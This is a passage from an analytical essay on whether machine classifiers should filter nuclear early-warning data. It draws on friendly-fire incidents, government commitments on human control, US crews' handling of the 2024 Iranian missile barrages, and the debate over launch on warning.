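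Accounts of the cause differ. Ukrainska Pravda's *Kuwaiti pilot accidentally downs three US F-15s over Kuwait* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that one Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot fired three missiles at the American jets. An Iranian drone had just killed six US service members at a port in Kuwait, and Kuwaiti officials were on edge when their radar detected approaching aircraft. The defence publisher Janes called the single-jet claim uncorroborated. Newdick (2026), in *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day*, examined an unverified video that appears to show the Kuwaiti fighter close enough for its pilot to see the target.

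If the video is genuine, the pilot could see the object directly, which a warning crew never can. A former F/A-18 pilot suggested to Newdick that ground controllers might have told the pilot to expect an enemy, and that "he's seen what he wanted to see". The former pilot found even that explanation barely plausible for three aircraft in a row.

In 1994, two American F-15 pilots visually misidentified two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq as hostile and shot them down, killing 26 people. Looking at the evidence directly is a weak check if someone has already told the observer what it is. An analyst who opens a clip labelled "ballistic missile, 93 percent" could make the same kind of mistake.

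Laird blames the Kuwaiti incident on unconnected air pictures rather than on any operator, and argues that a shared command system would probably have prevented it. Shared data would help if the defenders did not know where the American jets were, but it has not been enough in other cases. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, even though radar and radio link the ships of a battle group (Fortune, 2024). On 4 December 2026 an American aircraft fired on a US F-16, which crashed near the Strait of Hormuz after Iranian drone and missile attacks there. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, reports that the pilot survived and that the Pentagon will now call such events "incorrect targeting" instead of friendly fire.

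In nearly all these cases people were expecting an attack, and many had just been through one. A nuclear alarm during a crisis would reach officers in a similar state of mind. Yet these cases make people look less reliable than they are, because nobody counts the times frightened crews correctly held their fire. Air defence crews may also have only seconds and a single screen, whereas a nuclear alarm goes to several command centres, each of which can ask the others what their sensors show. This check depends on the centres having different evidence, so it would be much weaker if one classifier had sorted the data for all of them.

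### What states have promised

Governments have made several promises to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. Most of them concern the decision to launch.

| Promise | Status | What people should control | Does it cover filtering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US commitment, 2022 | Executive policy, which a president can change | All actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use | Probably, because of the word "informing" |
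| US-China statement, November 2024 | Political statement by two leaders | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| US defence act, December 2024 | Statement of policy in law | The steps that carry out the president's decision | Not explicitly |
| UN General Assembly resolution, December 2025 | Not legally binding | Nuclear command, control and communications systems that use AI | Only if those systems include early warning |

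The US-China statement is the narrowest. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two countries had never said this together before, but they didn't agree on a way to verify it. Either country could let a program choose which tracks its officers see and still keep the promise, as long as a person gave the order.

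A month later, Congress wrote its policy into the annual defence act, under which the use of artificial intelligence should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The act lists three safeguards: the functioning of the weapons, the checks that an order is authentic, and the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decision. All three concern what happens around or after the decision. Congress did not list reliable warning, though a lawyer could argue that it is also a nuclear safeguard.

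The General Assembly's resolution is about the risks of putting artificial intelligence into whole systems. The US military counts early warning as part of nuclear command and control, so by that definition the resolution would cover the filtering of sensor data. The United States and Russia both voted against it, so it has little influence over the two largest warning networks.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, calls on states to train personnel well enough to reduce the risk of automation bias. Kahn and colleagues report that a provisional text from the UN talks on autonomous weapons in May 2025 calls for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" the bias. Training would help a crew question a score, but no one can question a track that the software never displayed.

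An early version of the Political Declaration, which the United States published in February 2023, went further by calling for human control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out nuclear decisions. The final version, that November, left this out.

The American commitment of 2022 is the clearest promise to cover the filtering of warning data, but it leaves open what having a human "in the loop" means. On a strict reading, a person would have to be able to see every track before the system discarded it, which would defeat the purpose of a filter when there are many tracks. On a loose reading, it would be enough for an officer to approve the filter's cut-off months before the alarm. An intermediate rule might let the software hide tracks from the main display but require it to keep them available to the crew, and to show how many it had hidden and from which sensors. A sudden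 jump in that number would at least give the crew a reason to check the hidden tracks.

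## Is machine classification needed? The argument premise by premise

In 2021 Karl Hans Bläsius and Jörg Siekmann, two German computer scientists who study the risk of accidental nuclear war, summarized the case for letting machines sort warning data. They wrote that the growing number of sensors and satellites produces disproportionately more data about any given situation, and that militaries were therefore increasingly using artificial intelligence to classify sensor data and evaluate alarms. They thought such systems could be quite useful for reconnaissance and political assessment. But they rejected letting a computer decide to retaliate, because the data are uncertain and nobody can correct a mistaken counterstrike.

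Public examples were scarce at the time. NORAD had Pathfinder for its air defence radars, but Space Systems Command did not fund a learned filter for missile tracks until 2022. The claim that data growth makes such software necessary therefore rested more on reasoning than on experience. With its unstated steps included, the reasoning runs:

1. An alarm now brings far more data than it used to.
2. A warning crew cannot examine that data in the time available.
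3. Fixed rules, more staff and better displays cannot close the gap.
4. Trained classifiers can close it without losing real launches.
5. Machines should therefore sort the data before people judge it.

### How much of the data belongs to one alarm

Sensors produce more raw data than they used to, but little of it is relevant to any one alarm. The illustrative detector described earlier collects 88 gigabytes during a five-minute launch, but a crew judging the alarm needs only the about 50 megabytes that cover the missile and its surroundings.

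Colonel Alexander Rasmussen of the Space Development Agency said in March 2025 that "we'll have more data than we've ever known what to do with," according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *From Iran to Golden Dome* (2025). This was a prediction, and most of the satellites he had in mind are not yet in orbit. He also doubted whether operators could make sense of all the data even with systems able to process it, which is as much a problem of presenting data as of classifying it.

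Grim reports "tens of thousands" of infrared events from current sensors over two years, which could mean anything from 20,000 to 90,000. That is between just over one an hour and one every 12 minutes. A crew could handle either rate if the events were evenly spaced, so the difficulty must come when they arrive in bursts.

Some of the extra data is also duplicated, and a simple rule can remove the copies. According to Hayes, STRATCOM's 2011 instruction describes sensor reports travelling by two routes at once, a fast link for peacetime and a slower one more likely to survive an attack. Software deletes the second copy when it arrives, so the doubled traffic gives the crew nothing more to read. Two satellites' views of the same missile are harder to combine because they differ, but software can do much of that with geometry.

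The claim about data growth is more convincing when it refers to false tracks. Crews would need help on an ordinary day if they had to look at 1,200 false tracks for every launch, but the publicly available figures do not establish that they have to.

### What slowed the crews down in April 2024

The best public test of whether crews can keep up came on 13 April 2024, when Iran attacked Israel with about 120 ballistic missiles, 30 cruise missiles and 170 drones. Lieutenant General Douglas Schiess, who had led US space forces in the Middle East a decade earlier, recalled that the warning system of that time could handle "tens" of missiles at once.

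A sergeant who was on duty at Buckley described the crew's routine to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Two junior members processed the data and called out what they saw. Two crew chiefs agreed or objected aloud, and a fifth person moved between the chiefs to make sure everyone understood the situation the same way. The crew repeated these checks for each track, however many were waiting. Its members had only just begun working together, so they also said many things aloud that an experienced crew would have left unsaid.

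The reports then went to the Combined Space Operations Center in California, which warns US and allied forces. A major who ran operations there remembered "sheer chaos". The staff first worked out which sites were at risk, then whether any people or ships needed an immediate call, and only then looked at the overall state of the data.

The warnings got through, but Schiess told a conference in March 2025 that the performance "wasn't good enough", as Davis (2025) also reports in *Space Force and Air Force Leaders Discuss Missile Defense Strategy*. He named two faults, latency and "mistyping", which means identifying a missile as the wrong type.

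Mistyping is better evidence for machine classification than latency is, because identifying missile types is a task engineers train classifiers to do. But Schiess did not say how many missiles were mistyped, or whether people or software made the mistakes. Latency is harder to interpret because a delay can arise anywhere between the satellite and the soldiers being warned.

At least some of the difficulty arose after the crews had classified the missiles. When the major at the operations center said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Even Better’* that "data is a choke point", he was describing how his staff recorded events and passed them on. A faster classifier at Buckley would have delivered reports sooner to a center already struggling to handle them. None of the officers in these accounts blamed false tracks or the volume of raw images.

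### What had changed by October

On 1 October 2024 Iran fired about 200 ballistic missiles at Israel from several locations. The major said warning times and data quality were much better this time. *Seconds Matter* (Ayre 2026), an official profile of one of the officers involved, credits her team with using lessons from earlier in the year to cut processing times by more than 38 percent.

Most of the changes were ordinary. The warning squadrons built simulations from the April data and rehearsed with them. The operations center normally follows a script so that nobody misses a step, but during a barrage there was no time to finish it. Staff devised a shorter report that sent only the critical information to the people who needed it. They also removed some bottlenecks so that people and data systems could record far more events. Space Systems Command rushed out software updates that improved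 how the data appeared on screen.

Accounts differ on whether the Space Force added staff. Commanders of the warning unit said they had found ways to "surge" without extra personnel, whereas Schiess and another general said they had learned when to reinforce their crews. Both could be true if the unit brought in people it already had. Either way, better procedures and displays appear to have closed much of the gap.

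The comparison was not a controlled experiment. The October barrage consisted almost entirely of ballistic missiles, while the April one also included cruise missiles and drones. The October crew described in the magazine came from a different squadron, and the sources are mostly officers assessing their own service. Ayre also does not explain what "processing" included, so readers cannot tell how much of the 38 percent is due to training, shorter reports or software.

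To illustrate what an improvement of that size could achieve, suppose 120 missiles are launched at an even rate over five minutes and each pair of operators needs 20 seconds per track.

| Crew | Tracks checked per minute | Delay between the last launch and the last report |
|---|---|---|
| Two pairs | 6 | 15 minutes |
| Two pairs, each taking 38 percent less time | 9.7 | 7.4 minutes |
| Four pairs | 12 | 5 minutes |
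| Four pairs, each taking 38 percent less time | 19.4 | 1.2 minutes |

If the same 120 missiles were launched over an hour, two pairs would keep up easily. The spacing of launches matters as much as their number. With 1,200 missiles in five minutes, even the fastest crew in the table would finish almost an hour after the last launch, so people could not check every track in time if the attack were large enough.

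### When a crew does not need to check every track

A commander in the Middle East needs to know where each missile will land, because each one threatens different people. In a nuclear attack, NORAD first has to report only whether there is a threat to North America, and a sample of the tracks may be enough to determine that.

In the example, two pairs of operators would check 18 tracks in three minutes. If they chose the tracks at random and all 18 were missiles, they could conclude with 95 percent confidence that at least 85 percent of the tracks on the screen were real. Checking the rest would hardly change the first report. The calculation assumes that the tracks are independent, so this check would not have exposed the test scenario that filled NORAD's display in November 1979.

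Sampling works badly when a few missiles head for North America during a large regional barrage. A crew that picked 18 tracks at random from 200 would have a 9 percent chance of including one particular missile. Hayes quotes a passage of the STRATCOM instruction under which the warning system separates threatening events from others by characteristics such as location and direction of flight. Software could apply a fixed rule to the same measurements and put any track from outside the war zone at the top of the list. A missile launched by a submarine close to the fighting would be harder for the rule to pick out, and a classifier could help there by recognising the type of missile.

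### Letting the system send its own reports

One change made after April 2024 supports the case for automation more directly. Schiess said that crews using the Joint Tactical Ground Station, a regional missile-warning system that the Space Force took over from the Army, normally track each missile, identify its type and confirm the result before sending it out. "We knew that we had to be so much faster," he said, so the Space Force worked out when it could use "auto-release", which, as the name suggests, sends tracks without waiting for people to confirm each one. The magazine's account implies that auto-release was available by October.

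If training and displays had been enough, commanders would have had little reason to take this step. But Schiess did not say that auto-release used machine learning, and a program can send reports automatically using fixed rules. The episode therefore supports the claim that human confirmation takes too long in a barrage more strongly than the claim that only a trained classifier can replace it.

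Schiess also said that the Space Force would use auto-release only in a specific situation, for fear that it "might mistype that there's an attack against North America". Commanders deliberately did not use auto-release for nuclear warning, although it had helped in the Middle East. This fits STRATCOM's instruction, which sets different standards for regional and nuclear warning.

### The wars since 2024

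Later attacks have added little to this evidence. When Iran fired on the American base at al-Udeid in Qatar in June 2025, Buckley's crews had advance warning, according to the BBC's *'Sparring in space'*. They tracked the missiles and passed the data to air defence batteries. Because the crews knew what was coming, their success is weak evidence about whether a surprise attack would overload them.

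The war that began in February 2026 should have been a harder test because it lasted for weeks. Schiess had pointed out a year earlier that the 2024 engagement was over in a day, and said that crews were training for sustained combat. Tired people make more mistakes, and a second week of barrages might expose weaknesses that a single night does not. But the heaviest load may have been brief, because Iran's missile and drone launches declined rapidly after the first four days, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*.

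Officials have published no account of the crews' work in that war comparable to those from 2024. *No one can hear you screen* (Combs, 2026) reports that General Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, said in April 2026 that the military could detect Iranian launches and pass on the information "in real time". General Chance Saltzman, the head of the Space Force, listed missile warning among its contributions but declined to go into specifics (*Saltzman*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). Neither officer mentioned how long crews took, how many missiles they assigned to the wrong type or how much of the work software did. If the Space Force has measured whether people alone could have coped, the result is secret.

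### Whether a classifier would lose launches

Supporters of machine classification need to show only that a classifier would lose fewer real launches than an overloaded crew does. No test can show that it would never lose one, and even a long perfect record with ordinary launches would be little evidence of how it would perform in a large nuclear attack. But crews lose launches too, especially when they run out of time. Suppose half of all missiles fly in hours so busy that crews leave 10 percent of the tracks unexamined, and the other half fly in quiet hours when crews examine everything. Crews would then miss 5 percent of all missiles because of overload. A classifier that cleared the backlog but wrongly discarded 1 percent of missiles would reduce the loss to 1 percent if it ran all the time, or to 0.5 percent if crews used it only in busy hours.

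The answer depends heavily on how overloaded the crews are. If they left only 1 percent of tracks unexamined in the busy hours, they would miss 0.5 percent of missiles without a filter. Running a filter all the time would then double that share, and running it only in the busy hours would leave it unchanged. These numbers are invented. The real ones would have to come from the Space Force, which has published neither its crews' miss rate nor the filter's.

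If a filter operated only during a barrage, crews would have less experience of its mistakes and would be using it when they were least able to question it. Still, the example shows that a need for machine sorting during a barrage would not justify hiding tracks at other times.

### What supporters and sceptics claim

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that the US Congress created in 2018, supported the idea. Its final report, as quoted in Tamburrini's *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization of AI* (2023), recommended AI for early warning, launch detection and the fusion of data from several sensors "to validate single sensor detections and potentially eliminate false detections". The Commission also wanted people to make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and urged the United States to seek the same commitment from Russia and China.

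Validating a single sensor's detection can mean two different things. If software compares a satellite's detection with a radar's, it is applying dual phenomenology faster. If it only re-examines the satellite's own data, it may catch mistakes by the earlier software, but it cannot supply the second physical principle that the rule requires. The recommendation mentions fusion, which suggests the first meaning.

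Horowitz and colleagues put more weight on false alarms than on speed. They wrote that more advanced automation could improve operators' situational awareness and so reduce the risk of a false alarm. It could also help operators recognise threats and false cues in an "increasingly data-saturated" environment. The researchers described many of these gains as speculative.

Their support for machine learning is also weaker than it first appears. They generally use "automation" to mean older programs that follow rules written by people, and in 2019 they considered machine learning too immature to work without human control in nuclear operations. The technology has improved enormously since then, but their example of how to improve a warning system did not require machine learning. In 1983 the Soviet system showed Petrov the words "launch" and "missile strike", although the satellite had measured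 only a flash. If the display had shown only that there was a flash, he would have had a more accurate picture and less reason to trust the machine's interpretation, but he would have needed an extra step to work out what the flash meant.

Sankaran doubts that faster sorting would achieve much. The American system already passes information up the chain in stages, so senior leaders do not deal with raw data, and he expects that AI "might only add incremental improvements" to its speed and quality. He wrote this in 2019, before the barrages showed that the system could fall behind. But those delays affected crews and operations staff, and a president has never had to look through thousands of tracks, so Sankaran's point about senior leaders still stands.

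Sankaran would rather use AI to look for evidence that an alert is false. He proposes an algorithm, trained on past false alerts, that would give leaders under great stress a case for restraint. He cites the physicist Richard Garwin, who thought the existing system left leaders with little to do except approve what the sensors reported.

A program designed to look for signs that an alarm is false would give officers a reason to question it, which many warning displays do not. Training one would be difficult. Few known alarms reached senior officers, and their causes, which include the moon, a test scenario, a faulty chip, sunlit cloud and a research rocket, have little in common that software could learn. A program that answered "false alarm" every time would have been right about every warning of a nuclear missile attack so far, so past alarms cannot show whether a program would recognize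 a real one. A written list of checks, such as whether anyone is running a test and whether the sensors themselves report missiles, might achieve much of the same purpose.

In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, published by the London institute Chatham House, Messmer (2025) argues that AI in early warning could give leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis, but only if governments understand the risks better. Messmer worries most about false positives, the lack of data from nuclear crises, and neural networks whose reasoning people cannot follow. The article contrasts these networks with rule-based programs, which give consistent answers. Engineers can also make a trained network always give the same answer to the same data, but the answer remains difficult to explain. Messmer wants nuclear-armed states to discuss the role of AI in their systems and, if they cannot agree on a joint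 statement, to declare separately that they will not use it in launch decisions.

Bläsius and Siekmann spoke of evaluation as well as classification, but the argument from data volume is much weaker for evaluation. An officer deciding whether an opponent intends to attack has little evidence of that intention, and more satellites do not supply it. The Soviet Union tried to fill this gap during the Cold War with a computer program called VRYAN. According to Horowitz and colleagues, it compared Soviet and American strength and was supposed to identify when Soviet leaders would need to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to supply information that matched what the leadership already believed, so the program's results reinforced fears of an American attack. Using a machine to process more reports would not correct a bias that all the reports share.

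### What the saved minutes would be for

Much of the support for AI in early warning rests on the claim that it would give leaders more time. Tamburrini objects that checking the classifier's answer may use up the time saved, and people would have to check it carefully because a mistake could be catastrophic. If software reduced a three-minute judgement to one minute but officers needed 90 seconds to verify it, they would gain only 30 seconds. Skipping the check would save the full two minutes, but officers would then be relying on an unverified answer.

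The objection applies mainly to software that raises an alarm. A filter that discards tracks it classifies as false saves the crew from reviewing them and leaves more time to study those that remain. But the filter might discard a real missile, and Tamburrini's extra checking would not catch that error unless people also reviewed the discarded tracks.

Any minutes left could be used to respond faster instead of more carefully. Horowitz and colleagues call automation in nuclear command a "double-edged sword" because removing steps can give leaders more time to think but can also remove safeguards. The 2024 barrages show that a military under fire naturally uses the time for a faster response. Colonel Ernest Schmitt, who commanded the warning unit, said that earlier warning gave air defences more time to respond as well as letting people take shelter. Lieutenant General David Miller said that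 the rest of the military wanted tracking and targeting from the Space Force, not just "duck-and-cover" warning.

That is a sensible use of time in a regional war, where firing an interceptor at a false track wastes money but does not start a nuclear war. A nuclear launch is different because acting on a false alarm could start one. Blair's timetable also suggests that if a classifier let NORAD report at minute two instead of minute four, and officers notified the president two minutes earlier, the ground radars would still not detect the missile until minutes ten to fifteen. The president would spend both extra minutes knowing of an alarm that no radar had confirmed.

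Hearing about an alarm earlier does not force anyone to act earlier. The deadline for a decision depends on when the warheads land and how long the launch procedure takes, and a classifier changes neither. Officers could use the extra time to ask other command centres what their sensors show, look for a second satellite's view or find out whether someone had announced a rocket launch. But frightened advisers could easily waste that time by treating an early alarm as a reason to hurry. Commanders could guard against this by reserving the extra minutes for particular checks, or by requiring a radar report before anyone presents the president with launch options.

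### Giving up launch on warning

The argument depends on a deadline that comes partly from policy. Crews have about three minutes because the United States wants the option of firing its land-based missiles before an attack destroys them. If it gave up that option, officers could wait for radar data, and even for reports of explosions, before anyone considered retaliation. A false alarm that lasted half an hour would then be much less dangerous.

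Fred Iklé, a senior Pentagon official under President Reagan, said that anyone who promised a "totally reliable and safe launch on warning posture" was a fool. Sankaran quotes this, then asks how close AI could bring such a posture to being safe. One could equally read Iklé's remark as a reason to abandon the posture, since no improvement in classification would make it totally reliable.

Defenders of the option reply that an enemy who knew the silo-based missiles would stay in the ground might be more tempted to attack them. The strength of this reply depends on which other forces would survive the attack. American submarines at sea could still retaliate, but countries with more vulnerable forces would find it harder to wait. Horowitz and colleagues expect such countries to be more willing to accept risky automation, and report that Chinese officials fear a sudden attack that China's warning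 systems would miss.

The Soviet Union looked for another way to reduce the pressure on its leaders. Former Soviet officers described a system called Perimeter, which could detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and, if contact with the military leadership had failed, pass launch authority to officers in a bunker. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether it ever entered service. According to Horowitz and colleagues, it was meant to reassure Soviet leaders that retaliation would follow even if they waited, so that they would not have to act on an ambiguous warning. Perimeter had obvious dangers, but the reasoning behind it was sound, because a leader who is sure of being able to retaliate later has less need for a fast and perfect classifier now. Submarines can provide that assurance without passing launch authority to officers in a bunker.

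Rivals also cannot easily check a government's claim that it has given up launch on warning, because its missiles and sensors would look the same either way. This matters less for the danger of false alarms, since a country that changes its procedures becomes less likely to launch by mistake whether or not anyone believes it.

Early warning would remain useful if a state gave up launch on warning. Bombers would still need time to take off and leaders to reach shelter, but commanders can recall bombers, and leaders can leave the shelter. A missed launch would also do less harm. In the earlier example, a missed launch was 10,000 times as bad as checking a false track, which put the filter's cut-off at about 0.01 percent. If the ratio fell to 100, the cut-off would rise to about 1 percent, which developers could test with far fewer examples. Giving up launch on warning would therefore make a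 nuclear warning classifier both safer to use and less necessary.

It would not help the crews who handled Iran's barrages. Troops in the path of a missile need to be warned within minutes, whatever the president has decided about nuclear weapons.
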